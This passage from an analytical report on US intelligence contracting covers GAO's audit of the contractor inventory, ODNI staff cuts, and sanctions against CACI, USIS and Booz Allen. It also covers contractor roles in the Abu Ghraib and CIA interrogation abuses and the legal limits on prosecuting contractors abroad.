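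The sample therefore shows that poor documentation was common in the records that agencies allowed auditors to see. It does not show that the CIA could not document 37 percent of its contractors, or that four-fifths of all claims to unique expertise were unfounded. ODNI was also adding up the agencies' numbers for Congress without checking whether they were comparable. Two of the eight agencies could document almost all of their headcounts, so secrecy alone does not explain why the others could not. Officials at one of the others said that recreating the calculation for a large contract could take months.

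### What became of the recommendations

GAO lists ten outcomes for its recommendations, counting each agency separately. It closed five as implemented and five as not implemented.

Most of the improvements were to the inventory itself. ODNI convinced GAO that it would explain changes in method in its reports to Congress. Starting in fiscal year 2014, ODNI required agencies to list up to three functions for each contract and to identify work that was critical or closely associated with inherently governmental functions.

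Agencies made less progress on the rules for supervising such work. GAO had asked five agencies and departments to set deadlines for guidance that fully reflected Policy Letter 11-01. The Justice Department issued its guidance in 2019. The Energy and Treasury departments issued guidance that did not fully reflect the letter, ODNI did not produce any for its own staff, and the CIA never commented on the recommendation. GAO also wanted agencies to decide what mix of employees and contractors they needed for each function, but ODNI removed the workforce planning provisions from its directive in August 2015.

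The revised directive, ODNI's *Core Contract Personnel*, requires each agency to report the number and functions of its contract staff by the first Friday of December. ODNI's head of human capital must check the accuracy of at least two agencies' reports each year. The intelligence community has 18 members, so checking them all at that minimum pace would take nine years.

The directive also changed the acceptable reasons for using contractors. It dropped "specified service," which is an improvement, but loosened the definition of unique expertise. The definition used to cover only expertise that government personnel could not provide. It now covers "unique or specialized" expertise unavailable within the particular agency, even if another agency has plenty of it. A new audit might find better support for claims of unique expertise simply because the definition is looser.

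### Who keeps the inventory after the cuts at ODNI

ODNI must still send Congress the yearly estimates of contractor numbers and costs. Since a 2014 amendment to the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, it must also describe what contract collectors and analysts do. A later law, included in Counsel Stack's *Management of intelligence community personnel*, required the Director, from October 2018, to help agencies maintain "an appropriate mix" of employees and core contractors.

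The office responsible for all this has become much smaller. In August 2025, ODNI announced that it would shrink by more than 40 percent (ODNI, 2025). In July 2026, *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reported that ODNI's staff had fallen from about 2,000 in January 2025 to about 1,300 by mid-June 2026, and that the office was little more than half its former size. Days later, Bill Pulte, the acting director, announced a 30 percent staff reduction and a fifth round of terminations (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*).

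Jay Clayton, the new director, has since tried to reverse some of the cuts by asking some former staff to return, according to an NBC News report quoted in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026). He has so far focused on people whom other agencies had lent to ODNI, according to Lynch (2026) in *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings*.

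No public account shows whether the people who compile the contractor inventory kept their jobs. An undated ODNI page, *Policy and Strategy*, names the head of human capital as the official accountable for such matters but doesn't show the size of that official's staff. The 2025 plan also aimed to eliminate duplicate human resources tools across the intelligence community, according to 6abc's *Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%*. It is unknown whether any of those tools supported the inventory.

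The inventory would probably survive even a severe cut, because the head of each agency must count that agency's contractors. The checking of those counts is more vulnerable. Even before the cuts, ODNI officials told GAO that they lacked the staff for more extensive reviews and relied on agencies to report accurate numbers. A smaller team could still add up the December reports and send the total to Congress, but members could not easily tell that nobody had checked it.

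Officials told GAO that ceilings on government staff were a key factor in their decisions to use contractors. The law on workforce mix addressed this by providing that, from October 2018, intelligence personnel should not be managed according to a maximum number of employees or similar outside limit, according to the official text on govinfo. Yet Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate intelligence committee, has proposed capping ODNI at 650 full-time employees, the trade publication MeriTalk reports. If Congress imposed such a cap without reducing the office's duties, ODNI would have a strong reason to hire contractors.

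### The penalties available against a firm

When a company performs badly, the agency's simplest remedy is to stop buying from it. The agency can decline to extend the contract or terminate it for convenience, which requires no proof that the company did anything wrong. A company terminated for convenience recovers its costs and a reasonable profit on the work it has done, but not the profit it expected from the rest. If the company has failed to perform, the agency can terminate for default and may charge it the extra cost of a replacement. The company can contest a default termination, and the agency must then defend its reasons.

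Debarment is broader because it generally applies across the executive branch, and it usually lasts up to three years. An agency can also suspend a firm during an investigation. The firm receives notice of the grounds and can respond.

Debarment is meant to protect the government from irresponsible contractors, not to punish them. A company that has dismissed the culprits and tightened its controls can therefore argue that it is now a responsible contractor. Officials may attribute an employee's misconduct to the company if it occurred in connection with his duties, or if the company knew of it or approved. Misconduct is easier to attribute to the company when a manager falsifies reports to earn it a bonus than when an employee deceives it and steals secrets for his own reasons.

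Debarring a large intelligence contractor would also hurt the agencies that use it. Existing contracts can continue, but an agency would need a compelling reason to renew them or place new ones. Without one, it might have to replace hundreds of cleared specialists. A firm that is hard to replace therefore has some protection from debarment, even if nobody intends to favor it.

Under the False Claims Act, an anti-fraud law from the Civil War, a company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. A private person with inside knowledge can bring the case on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, which makes enforcement less dependent on the agency that hired the company. But an insider on a classified contract can't simply hand the evidence to a lawyer. And if the agency kept paying after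 it learned the truth, the company can argue that the falsehood didn't affect the decision to pay.

### CACI and USIS

CACI remained eligible for government contracts after its employees worked as interrogators at Abu Ghraib. The General Services Administration, which manages many of the government's umbrella contracts, considered excluding the company in 2004 but decided against it. The agency reviewed the use of an information technology agreement to supply interrogators, not the treatment of prisoners, so its decision did not settle whether CACI bore any responsibility for abuse.

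USIS began as a government office that investigated applicants for federal jobs and security clearances. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) turned it into a private company in 1996, and it later did a background check on Edward Snowden. In 2011 Blake Percival, a former USIS manager, sued the company under the False Claims Act, and the Justice Department joined the case. The government alleged that between 2008 and 2012 USIS had passed off at least 665,000 background checks as complete when it had not done the required quality review.

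OPM decided in 2014 not to renew the company's contracts, after hackers broke into its systems. Its parent company filed for bankruptcy early the next year. In an August 2015 settlement, the company gave up at least $30 million that it said OPM owed it, without a court finding that it was liable. The settlement, about $45 for each disputed check, did far less damage to the company than losing its main customer.

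The False Claims Act suited the USIS case unusually well. The company sold a standard product in large numbers and billed for each one, so investigators could identify and count the claims they considered false. A company whose employees mistreat a prisoner does not submit a comparable bill for the mistreatment. A lawyer could argue that the company had falsely promised to follow the rules, but would have to show that it knew the promise was false and that the promise mattered to the government's decision to pay.

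### Booz Allen after Snowden and Martin

Booz Allen Hamilton dismissed Snowden in 2013, soon after he identified himself as the source of the leaked NSA documents. Three years later the FBI arrested Harold Martin, another Booz Allen employee who had worked at the NSA. Martin had been taking secret material home for about two decades while working for a series of contractors, and prosecutors estimated the digital data at roughly 50 terabytes. He pleaded guilty in 2019 to retaining national defense information, and a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison.

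The government did not debar Booz Allen over either case, and the NSA remains one of its customers. This is defensible, because Martin had begun hoarding documents long before Booz Allen hired him, and other employers and the agencies themselves had failed to notice. Both men also took material from government systems, which the NSA was responsible for protecting. But the government never fully explained to the public what Booz Allen had done wrong, if anything, or what it had changed, though two such cases at one company in three years would seem to justify doing so.

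Booz Allen's largest known penalty was the $377 million it agreed to pay in 2023 to settle allegations under the False Claims Act that it had charged the government for costs of its commercial and foreign business. A former employee had started the case, and the company did not admit liability. Improper billing leaves accounts that a lawyer can examine and a financial loss that a court can triple. When an employee steals secrets, he can go to prison, but the firm can plausibly present itself as another of his victims.

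### The Treasury's cancellation of 31 contracts

In January 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent penalized Booz Allen over a leak by canceling all 31 of his department's contracts with the company, which were worth $4.8 million a year and had total obligations of $21 million. In *Treasury Cancels Contracts with Booz Allen Hamilton* (2026), the department blamed the company for failing to protect taxpayers' confidential information.

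The leaker was Charles Littlejohn, a Booz Allen employee who worked on contracts for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the Treasury's tax agency. Between 2018 and 2020 he stole tax records, including President Trump's, and gave them to The New York Times and ProPublica. The IRS has determined that the breach affected about 406,000 taxpayers. Littlejohn pleaded guilty and received a five-year prison sentence in 2024. Prosecutors said he had sought the job to get Trump's tax returns and had worked out how to extract the data without arousing suspicion (Hussein, 2026, *Trump's latest retribution hits Booz Allen*).

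One can see the cancellation as an overdue sanction. The breach was enormous, and the company had supplied the man responsible. If agencies never take business away after such a failure, a contractor has less reason to spend its own money preventing the next one. The Treasury did not have to prove that the company had committed a crime before buying elsewhere, and earlier officials' inaction was no reason to keep the contracts forever. Booz Allen had also employed Snowden and Martin, so its customers had grounds to ask whether it managed trusted staff well.

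Others see the decision as political retribution. Hussein's Associated Press report places it among the administration's efforts to punish perceived enemies of the president and his allies. The timing supports this interpretation, since the Treasury acted more than five years after the thefts ended and about two years after the sentence. Booz Allen said that it had helped the investigators and that the government had thanked it. The company also kept extensive contracts with the Defense Department, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies, some of which give it access to information at least as sensitive as tax returns. However, Booz Allen had recently contributed to Trump's White House ballroom project, which weakens the case for retribution.

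The two explanations are compatible, since an official may impose a deserved penalty mainly because the victim was the president. No department publicly canceled all of its contracts with the firm after the Snowden and Martin cases, which suggests that the victim's identity mattered. Or the new Treasury secretary may simply have been less tolerant than his predecessors, and the public evidence doesn't show what his motive was.

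The canceled contracts brought in only about 0.04 percent of Booz Allen's annual revenue, but its share price fell about 11 percent, from $102 on the Friday before the announcement to $91 on the Monday it was made. Investors may have feared that other agencies would cancel contracts too. In this respect the company was more exposed than the IRS, because a government office whose own employee leaks records has no shareholders, and its parent department cannot take its business to a competitor.

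Booz Allen's main defense was that it does not store taxpayer data on its systems and cannot monitor activity on government networks. If that is true, the IRS was in the better position to catch Littlejohn copying files, while Booz Allen was responsible for hiring and managing him. In its announcement, the Treasury did not say which safeguard the company should have had, or examine what the IRS had missed. To debar Booz Allen, the government would have had to give the company notice of its grounds and consider its answer. By canceling the contracts instead, the Treasury could penalize the company without publicly establishing who had failed to do what.

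## Contract interrogators at Abu Ghraib and in the CIA detention program

Contractors helped question prisoners in two detention programs of the 2000s. The Army ran one at Abu Ghraib prison, near Baghdad, and the CIA ran the other at secret sites abroad. The public knows much more about these programs than about what went wrong at Booz Allen. Army generals investigated Abu Ghraib, and a Senate committee investigated the CIA program. Contractors and government employees both took part in the abuse, so one can compare what happened to each group afterward.

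### How CACI and Titan came to the prison

In the summer of 2003, a few months after the invasion of Iraq, the Army had thousands of prisoners and too few interrogators. It got help from an Interior Department office, located on an Army base in Arizona, that made purchases for other agencies for a fee. The office already had an umbrella agreement for information technology with a company whose business CACI had just bought. It ordered interrogators under that agreement, which was faster than holding a competition.

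GAO concluded in 2005 that the orders went beyond the scope of the agreement. It also found that Interior and Army officials had let the company do part of the government's job in arranging the purchase. Major General George Fay, who conducted the Army's investigation of military intelligence at the prison, found that a CACI employee had helped write the description of the work CACI would be paid to do.

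Buying interrogators this way also weakened supervision. The contracting officer was in Arizona and worked for a department with no other business at Abu Ghraib. Officers who worked with the CACI interrogators every day told Fay that nobody had given them guidance on how to use contract interrogators.

Titan, a San Diego company, supplied interpreters under an older contract with the Army's intelligence command. Few of the soldiers spoke Arabic, so Titan's interpreters sat in on interrogations and saw much of what happened.

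### Who gave the orders

At Abu Ghraib, one Army brigade of military police guarded the prisoners, and a military intelligence brigade under Colonel Thomas Pappas questioned them. CACI's interrogators worked with the intelligence brigade and, as contractors, were not supposed to command soldiers. The guards had their own officers, but on November 19, 2003, during the period of the worst abuse, the Army also put Pappas in command of the whole base.

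In the *Taguba Report* of March 2004, Major General Antonio Taguba found that the guards had been working for the interrogators. Interrogators from military intelligence and other agencies had asked guards to "set the conditions" for questioning. No one had given the guards' brigade this task, and the requests came at a much lower level, usually by word of mouth. Taguba also confirmed "sadistic, blatant, and wanton criminal abuses" between October and December 2003, including beatings, sexual humiliation and the use of dogs to terrify prisoners.

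Sergeant Javal Davis, one of the guards, told investigators that he had heard intelligence staff say things like "Loosen this guy up for us" and "Make sure he has a bad night." The staff later complimented Corporal Charles Graner, who ran the cellblock at night, on how quickly prisoners were talking. Graner complained that he never got the requests in writing. Another guard, Specialist Jason Kennel, said intelligence staff had told him to take away prisoners' mattresses and clothes, but that they needed to give him paperwork if they wanted that done. Taguba, who also had about fifty witness statements and the photographs, accepted that the requests were real, even though these guards had an obvious interest in blaming someone else.

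Several witnesses told Fay that employees of the contractor CACI seemed to be supervising soldiers, and one organization chart put a CACI employee in charge of a section with soldiers under him. According to a law firm's commentary published by Chambers, evidence at a later civil trial showed a "command vacuum" in which CACI staff effectively directed military police. CACI argued that the Army controlled its interrogators, but the court found substantial evidence that the company had kept practical control, since its manager at the prison screened the interrogators' qualifications, monitored interrogations and reported to headquarters daily.

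### What Taguba and Fay found about the contractors

Taguba suspected four people of being directly or indirectly responsible for the abuse, and two of them were contractors. The other two were Pappas and Lieutenant Colonel Steven Jordan, who had run the interrogation center. Taguba said one of the contractors, CACI interrogator Steven Stefanowicz, had allowed or instructed guards to set conditions for interrogations and "clearly knew his instructions equated to physical abuse." He also concluded that Stefanowicz had lied to the investigators, and he recommended that Stefanowicz lose his job and security clearance.

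Taguba recommended a reprimand and a further inquiry for Colonel Pappas, who commanded the whole intelligence brigade. This was a lighter penalty than the dismissal he recommended for Stefanowicz, the contractor. But the Army could reprimand Pappas itself, while it had to rely on CACI to dismiss Stefanowicz.

The other contractor, an interpreter named John Israel, had no security clearance. He denied having seen any violations, but several witnesses contradicted him. Taguba listed him as a CACI employee, but he worked for a subcontractor of Titan. Since Taguba and his investigators got this wrong, soldiers on the night shift probably couldn't tell which company employed a contractor either.

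Taguba's team also observed firsthand that the contractors had little supervision. Passages reprinted in the Los Angeles Times' *Excerpts From Prison Inquiry* describe contract staff who "wandered about with too much unsupervised free access in the detainee area." Fay similarly found no credible oversight of CACI's performance under its contract.

Both contractors and soldiers were poorly trained. About 35 percent of the contract interrogators had no formal military training in interrogation, although some had relevant experience from elsewhere. The guards' battalion and company had received no training in running a detention facility before they went to Iraq, and Taguba found few copies of the Geneva Conventions in the prison.

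Fay's inquiry produced the only official count that compares military intelligence personnel with contractors. The Department of Defense, presenting his findings in August 2004, said investigators had accused 23 military intelligence personnel and 4 contractors of abuse, and another 6 personnel and 2 contractors of failing to report it. Of the four contractors accused of abuse, two worked for CACI and two for Titan, according to *Army Abu Ghraib Report Faults Military Intelligence*, a news report collected by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. CACI responded that it did not condone illegal behavior and would act if the allegations were substantiated. Titan promised to cooperate.

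Contractors were thus about 15 percent of those accused of abuse on the intelligence side. We can't judge from this figure alone whether they were more likely than soldiers to mistreat prisoners, because that depends on how many contractors worked there and how much contact they had with prisoners. The count also leaves out the military police, who committed most of the abuse in the photographs.

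### The psychologists who designed the CIA's techniques

The CIA used contractors much earlier in the process, to decide what its interrogators would do. The main public account is the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). In *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation*, Senator Dianne Feinstein (2014) announced the release of a summary of about 500 pages. The full study of more than 6,700 pages is still secret.

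Two contract psychologists are central to the Senate Intelligence Committee's report on the CIA detention program. The report uses false names for them, but ABC News and others identified them as James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen. Both had worked at an Air Force survival school, which puts American personnel through mock captivity to prepare them for capture by an enemy that ignores the Geneva Conventions. Neither had conducted a real interrogation or specialized in al-Qaeda.

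In 2002 the CIA captured Abu Zubaydah, the first detainee in its program. Mitchell and Jessen proposed using the school's methods to make him talk. Their theory drew on "learned helplessness," the psychologists' term for when an animal or person who cannot escape pain stops trying to. They listed techniques including waterboarding, slamming a prisoner against a wall and keeping him awake for days. In July 2002, after what the Senate Intelligence Committee called "very limited internal deliberation," the CIA asked the Justice Department to approve a set of these techniques. The department approved them on August 1.

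The psychologists then used the techniques they had devised on some of the CIA's most important prisoners. They also assessed whether prisoners, including those they were interrogating, were psychologically fit to undergo more, and they helped judge whether the techniques worked. This was a conflict of interest, because they were evaluating their own methods and their own use of them.

The committee considered some of their work inherently governmental, and so off limits to contractors. Its examples were assessing the program's effectiveness, dealing with foreign intelligence services on the CIA's behalf, and taking part in interrogations of prisoners in foreign custody.

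### The company and its contract

In 2005 Mitchell and Jessen formed a company to do their work for the CIA, which gave it a contract without competitive bidding. The company supplied interrogators, psychologists, debriefers (who question prisoners who are already cooperating) and security staff. It ran a project called the "Terrorist Think Tank," in which its staff talked at length with detainees to learn how terrorists thought. The CIA also paid the company to write the history of the detention program.

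The company and the CIA became hard to tell apart. The company hired former CIA officers, including a former chief of the division that supervised the detention program, who became the company's chief operating officer. The CIA certified the company's office to hold highly classified information, posted an officer there and connected it to the agency's internal computer networks.

The committee gave these figures for the money involved:

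| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Value of the 2006 contract if the CIA used every option | More than $180 million |
| Amount the contractors received before the contract ended in 2009 | $81 million |
| CIA payments to the company, 2005–2010 | More than $75 million |
| Separate payments to the two psychologists as individuals | $1.5 million and $1.1 million |
| Limit of the 2007 agreement to cover legal costs | $5 million |
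| Legal costs the company billed, 2007–2012 | $1.1 million |

Most of the $81 million went to the company, which had to pay for interrogators, guards and an office, although people often quote the figure as if the two men had kept it all. The committee did not say how much was profit. The individual payments may explain part of the difference between the $81 million and the $75 million.

In the 2007 agreement, the CIA indemnified the company and its employees, promising to bear costs that would otherwise fall on them. The agreement covered the cost of defending a criminal prosecution, among other things, and obliged the agency to keep paying the company's legal bills until 2021. Such an agreement reduces a contractor's financial risk from legal fees, but it does not protect anyone from a prison sentence.

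The best-known figure in the study is the contractors' share of the CIA unit that ran detention and interrogation, which reached 85 percent in 2008. The program was ending by then, as the CIA last used the techniques in November 2007 and held no one after April 2008. Most prisoners went through the program when it relied much less on contractors. Of the 119 known prisoners, at least 113 arrived before the end of 2004, before the company existed.

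### How the CIA and the psychologists replied

In a June 2013 reply, released the following year, the CIA (2014) accepted the criticism of the psychologists' overlapping roles. It acknowledged that the company's contract had called for the two men to evaluate techniques they had devised, and said it had taken steps to keep such clauses out of its contracts.

The CIA rejected the charge that the psychologists had "no relevant experience," replying that they had the closest expertise available when the program began, including years at the survival school and research papers on captivity and learned helplessness. This defense has some merit, since few people in the US government had studied how prisoners break down. But training pilots to withstand an abusive captor does not teach someone to judge whether a broken prisoner is telling the truth, which is what the CIA needed. The committee also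 noted that the agency had not consulted the parts of government that had interrogation experience.

The CIA pointed out that the company had received less than half of the $180 million, which is consistent with the committee's own figures. The agency also complained more generally that the committee had relied on documents and interviewed none of the participants. The committee replied that a criminal investigation had made interviews impossible for most of its inquiry, and it drew on interviews that the CIA's inspector general had already conducted.

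Mitchell has defended the program in interviews, a memoir and court. He argues mainly that government lawyers had approved the techniques, that his superiors at the CIA wanted them used, and that the results saved lives. He wrote that he and Jessen had wanted to stop waterboarding Abu Zubaydah and that headquarters insisted on more. At a hearing at Guantánamo Bay in 2020, he testified that he would do it again. In 2017, when the two men settled a lawsuit by former prisoners, they maintained that the abuse of those prisoners had occurred without their knowledge or consent.

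### What happened to the people involved

Courts-martial convicted eleven enlisted soldiers over Abu Ghraib. The US Army charged one of them, Staff Sergeant Ivan Frederick, with conspiracy, dereliction of duty, maltreatment, assault and an indecent act. No court convicted an officer of abusing prisoners, and no US prosecutor charged any contractor at the prison.

| Person | Position | Consequence |
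|---|---|---|
| Charles Graner | Army guard | 10 years in prison |
| Ivan Frederick | Army guard | 8 years in prison |
| Lynndie England | Soldier in the guards' company | 3 years in prison |
| Armin Cruz and Roman Krol | Army intelligence soldiers | 8 and 10 months in prison |
| Steven Jordan | Army officer, interrogation center | Acquitted of mistreating prisoners; reprimand for disobeying an order, later canceled |
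| Thomas Pappas | Commander, intelligence brigade | Lost his command; reprimand and $8,000 fine |
| Janis Karpinski | General commanding the guards' brigade | Lost her command; demoted to colonel |
| Steven Stefanowicz | CACI interrogator | No criminal charge |
| Adel Nakhla | Titan interpreter | Fired; no criminal charge |
| CIA officer in charge of the site where Gul Rahman died | CIA employee | CIA leaders overruled a proposed sanction |
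| James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen | CIA contractors | No criminal charge; contract ended in 2009; lawsuit settled |

The Army Inspector General, in *Alleged Improprieties by BG Janis Karpinski*, upheld the charge of dereliction of duty against Karpinski but found no adequate support for Taguba's claims that she had misled investigators and disobeyed an order.

Rank did a lot to determine who was punished for the abuse at Abu Ghraib, as did being a soldier or a contractor. Enlisted soldiers went to prison, while their commanders lost posts and pay. Nakhla, a contractor whom Taguba listed as a suspect alongside the guards, lost his job. This was partly because a court-martial could try soldiers but could not at that time readily try civilian contractors. Prosecutors also had photographs of the guards, whereas a case against an interrogator would have depended largely on what guards remembered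 him asking for.

Unlike any soldier or general, CACI was eventually ordered to pay damages to former prisoners. A jury awarded three men $42 million in 2024, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in March 2026, according to the men's lawyers in the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Victory for Abu Ghraib Torture Survivors* (2026).

Being a contractor made much less difference to accountability in the CIA program than at Abu Ghraib. The detainee Gul Rahman died, probably of cold, in November 2002 after CIA staff left him partly naked and chained to a concrete floor. The agency's leaders overruled a board that wanted to discipline the inexperienced officer in charge of the site. The CIA later admitted that it had been wrong to hold no one formally accountable for the death, and that its reviews had not looked high enough up the chain of command. A special prosecutor examined about a hundred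 detainee cases and brought no charges against employees or contractors.

In six accountability proceedings from 2003 to 2012, the CIA reviewed 30 employees and contractors and sanctioned 16 of them. It did not publish how many of the 16 were contractors or how severe most of the sanctions were. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the agency rarely held either group to account. David Passaro, a contractor, was the only person to go to prison for beating a prisoner while working for the CIA in these years. The beating took place at an Army base in Afghanistan, outside the detention program.

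### Whether contracting caused the abuse

Ali Soufan, a former FBI agent who questioned Abu Zubaydah before the psychologists took over, argues that outsourcing led to the CIA's worst practices, as Molloy (2014) reports in *How the CIA Outsourced Torture*. His argument is plausible, because the CIA had concluded from its own past that coercion produced false answers, and had told Congress so, before it adopted a list of coercive techniques from two outsiders.

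CIA officials were considering coercion before the psychologists gave them a list of techniques. In November 2001, months before Abu Zubaydah's capture, agency lawyers circulated a draft memorandum on whether an official who tortured someone to save lives could plead necessity. The CIA says the lawyers were warning that such a defense was untested. Even so, the lawyers are unlikely to have researched it unless someone thought it might be needed. Officials at headquarters asked for the techniques, and the Justice Department approved them.

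The contractors wrote the list of techniques that the lawyers reviewed, so legal approval does not settle how much the contractors mattered. The Senate Intelligence Committee also found that the CIA had given the lawyers inaccurate information about how it treated prisoners and what it learned from them, and that some interrogators used techniques nobody had approved. The agency conceded some inaccuracies but denied deliberately misleading anyone. Without Mitchell and Jessen, the CIA might well have used harsh methods anyway, but it would have had to find them elsewhere and might have consulted someone with more knowledge of interrogation.

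Some of the worst treatment occurred where contractors were not in charge. The CIA site where Rahman died held more than half of the program's prisoners, and a junior CIA officer with no relevant experience ran it. Untrained agency staff there conducted harsh interrogations without authorization or supervision.

At Abu Ghraib too, the people beating and humiliating prisoners were mostly soldiers. In the summary of his inquiry, the *AR 15-6 Investigation of the 800th Military Police Brigade*, Taguba held the perpetrators individually responsible and also blamed the command climate, an unclear command structure and poor training. He did not list the use of contractors as a separate cause. Some service members did not go along with the abuse. William Kimbro, a Navy dog handler, refused to take part in improper interrogations despite pressure from intelligence staff, and Joseph Darby, a soldier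 in the guards' company, gave evidence to investigators. Contracting seems to have contributed to the abuse, but probably less than the failures of Army commanders.

### What contracting added

Contractors made an already confused chain of command more confusing. Guards at Abu Ghraib would have received informal requests from Army interrogators and other agencies even without CACI. But an Army interrogator had a rank and a commander who could discipline him, while a guard could not easily find out what authority a civilian contractor had or whom to complain to about him.

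At the CIA, contracting gave some of the people running the program a financial interest in its survival. A CIA officer may also want a program to continue, to protect his career or avoid admitting a terrible mistake, but he doesn't own a company whose main business depends on it. The CIA brought only six new prisoners into the program after 2004, while it paid Mitchell and Jessen's company more than $75 million. The company also worked with prisoners already in custody, but its contract lasted until mid-2009, more than a year after the last prisoner had left.

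It is harder to show that money changed how anyone treated a prisoner. In September 2007, when the program's last detainee, Muhammad Rahim, was refusing to give useful information, one of the two psychologists suggested that the CIA either give him more comforts for a week or two before returning to the harsh techniques, or drop the "battle of wills" and try to recruit him. The psychologist warned that recruitment would be slow and would work best if Rahim expected to stay in CIA custody indefinitely. This could be read as a contractor trying to prolong his work, but recruitment was also gentler than the sleep deprivation the CIA used next. Rahim's interrogation produced no intelligence reports.

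Self-evaluation did clearer damage, though it was not limited to contractors. Two senior CIA officers reviewed the program in 2004 and two outsiders reviewed it in 2005, but all four relied heavily on what people inside the program told them. One of the outsiders admitted lacking the expertise to judge the techniques but still called the program a "great success." According to the committee, no reviewer independently checked whether the intelligence the CIA credited to the techniques had come from them.

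The psychologists' assessments of prisoners were more dangerous, because a finding that a man could take no more was one of the few things that might have stopped his interrogation. The CIA saw the problem early, and in 2003 headquarters ruled that no contractor could issue the official psychological assessment of a prisoner. Yet the agency's later contract with Mitchell and Jessen's company included evaluating the two men's own techniques.

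## When contractor staff can be prosecuted

Several contractors whom investigators accused of abusing prisoners in the 2000s were never criminally charged, partly because they were overseas. A contract analyst who assaults a colleague in Virginia breaks the same laws as a government employee would, but most US criminal laws don't apply abroad. To charge an American with an assault overseas, prosecutors must find a law that covers either the place or the person's job.

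Laws that protect secrets have fewer limits of this kind. The Espionage Act, the main law against leaking defense information, covers acts at home or abroad and makes no exception for contractors. A lesser law against removing classified documents expressly covers contractors and consultants as well as government officers and employees.

### Which laws apply abroad

The armed forces used to court-martial civilians who accompanied them overseas. The Supreme Court ended this practice in 1957 and 1960, ruling that military trials denied civilians some of their constitutional rights. That left many crimes to the host country, which often declined to prosecute when the victim was another American, according to the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit in *United States of America v. Nicholas Abram Slatten* (2017).

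Congress passed the Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act (MEJA) in 2000 to fill the gap. The U.S. Code's *Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* chapter allows federal courts to try civilians who commit crimes while working for or accompanying the armed forces abroad, if the crime would carry more than a year in prison in the United States. At first the act covered only people connected with the Defense Department. CACI's interrogators had come to Abu Ghraib under an Interior Department contract, and Senator Jeff Sessions warned that prosecutors might be unable to use the act against contractors like them.

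In October 2004 Congress extended MEJA to other agencies' employees and contractors, but only to the extent that their employment "relates to supporting the mission" of the Defense Department overseas. The extension could not apply to earlier conduct at Abu Ghraib, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. But the gap in the original act doesn't explain every decision not to prosecute there. Titan's interpreters worked under an Army contract, so the original act already covered them, and prosecutors did not charge them either.

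Congress also revived courts-martial for some civilians in 2006. Military law had applied to civilians accompanying the armed forces in the field only during a declared war, and Congress extended it to "contingency operations" such as those in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Congressional Research Service's *Private Security Contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan* predicted that a contractor would probably challenge such a trial on constitutional grounds. In 2008, the Army court-martialed Alaa Mohammad Ali, an interpreter in Iraq who had stabbed a colleague, and the highest military court upheld his conviction. But the judges relied on Ali's being a citizen of Iraq and Canada, so it is still unclear whether the military can try an American contractor.

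Contractor staff can also be prosecuted under federal law for crimes such as assault if they commit them within the "special maritime and territorial jurisdiction" of the United States, which has long included domestic military bases and American ships at sea. In 2001 the Patriot Act added the premises of US diplomatic, military and other government missions in foreign countries, and their staff's residences. The U.S. Code's *Special maritime and territorial jurisdiction of the United States defined* limits this addition to offenses committed by or against a US national, and excludes offenders whom MEJA covers.

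The torture and war crimes statutes apply much more widely, but only to grave acts. Torture is an act intended to inflict severe pain or suffering on a prisoner, committed by someone acting with official authority. War crimes include torture, cruel treatment and other serious violations of the laws of war. Both statutes can apply to contractors, but US prosecutors are not known to have used either against an American who questioned prisoners for an intelligence agency.

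### The same assault by four people

Suppose an American interrogator abroad hits a shackled prisoner several times with a heavy flashlight and leaves him badly bruised. On a US base this could be assault with a dangerous weapon, a felony. The injuries are probably not severe enough for the torture or war crimes statutes.

| Interrogator | At an established US base | In a foreign government's prison |
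|---|---|---|
| Soldier | Military law | Military law |
| Defense Department contractor | MEJA, and perhaps military law | MEJA, and perhaps military law |
| CIA officer whose job does not support a military mission | Special territorial jurisdiction | Probably no US law |
| CIA contractor whose job does not support a military mission | Special territorial jurisdiction | Probably no US law |

A CIA contractor is harder to prosecute than a soldier or a Defense Department contractor, but no harder to prosecute than a CIA officer. The Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act (MEJA) would cover both the CIA contractor and the officer if their jobs supported a military mission. The gap comes from working for the CIA, whether the agency or a company pays their salary.

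Nationality can affect whether contractor staff can be prosecuted. CIA officers are US citizens, but companies also hire foreigners. The 2001 provision does not apply if a foreign contractor beats a foreign prisoner, and MEJA excludes citizens and ordinary residents of the host country.

The host country might prosecute any of the four, unless it has agreed not to. In Iraq, the US-led occupation authority gave contractors immunity from Iraqi courts for acts performed under their contracts, and that immunity lasted until 2009.

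### David Passaro

David Passaro, a former Army special forces medic, was a CIA contractor at Asadabad, a US Army base in northeastern Afghanistan, in June 2003. Abdul Wali, a local man whom the Americans suspected of organizing rocket attacks on the base, turned himself in for questioning. Over two days Passaro hit him with a heavy flashlight and kicked him in the groin hard enough to lift him off the ground. Wali became delirious, asked his guards to shoot him, and died on June 21.

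MEJA did not yet cover CIA contractors, so prosecutors relied on the Patriot Act provision, in the first case brought under it. Passaro argued that Asadabad was not the "premises" of a US military mission. The trial judge had treated any site of a military operation as such premises. On appeal, in *United States v. Passaro* (2009), Judge Motz considered that too broad because it might cover anywhere in Afghanistan that a soldier pitched a tent. She instead considered the site's size, how long the United States had controlled it, what it had built there, how many Americans used it and whether the host government consented. She found that Asadabad qualified because it covered about 25 acres behind a ten-foot wall and US forces had held it for about 18 months.

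A secret prison that the CIA ran for years might pass the same test, but a house it borrowed for a week to question one man probably would not. Two government lawyers seem to have taken a much narrower view. According to the blog emptywheel's *David Passaro Threatened to Expose the SERE-Torture Tie*, they drew up principles in early 2003 under which a court could convict a CIA interrogator only of torture or war crimes. Motz's ruling contradicts this, at least for interrogations at an established base.

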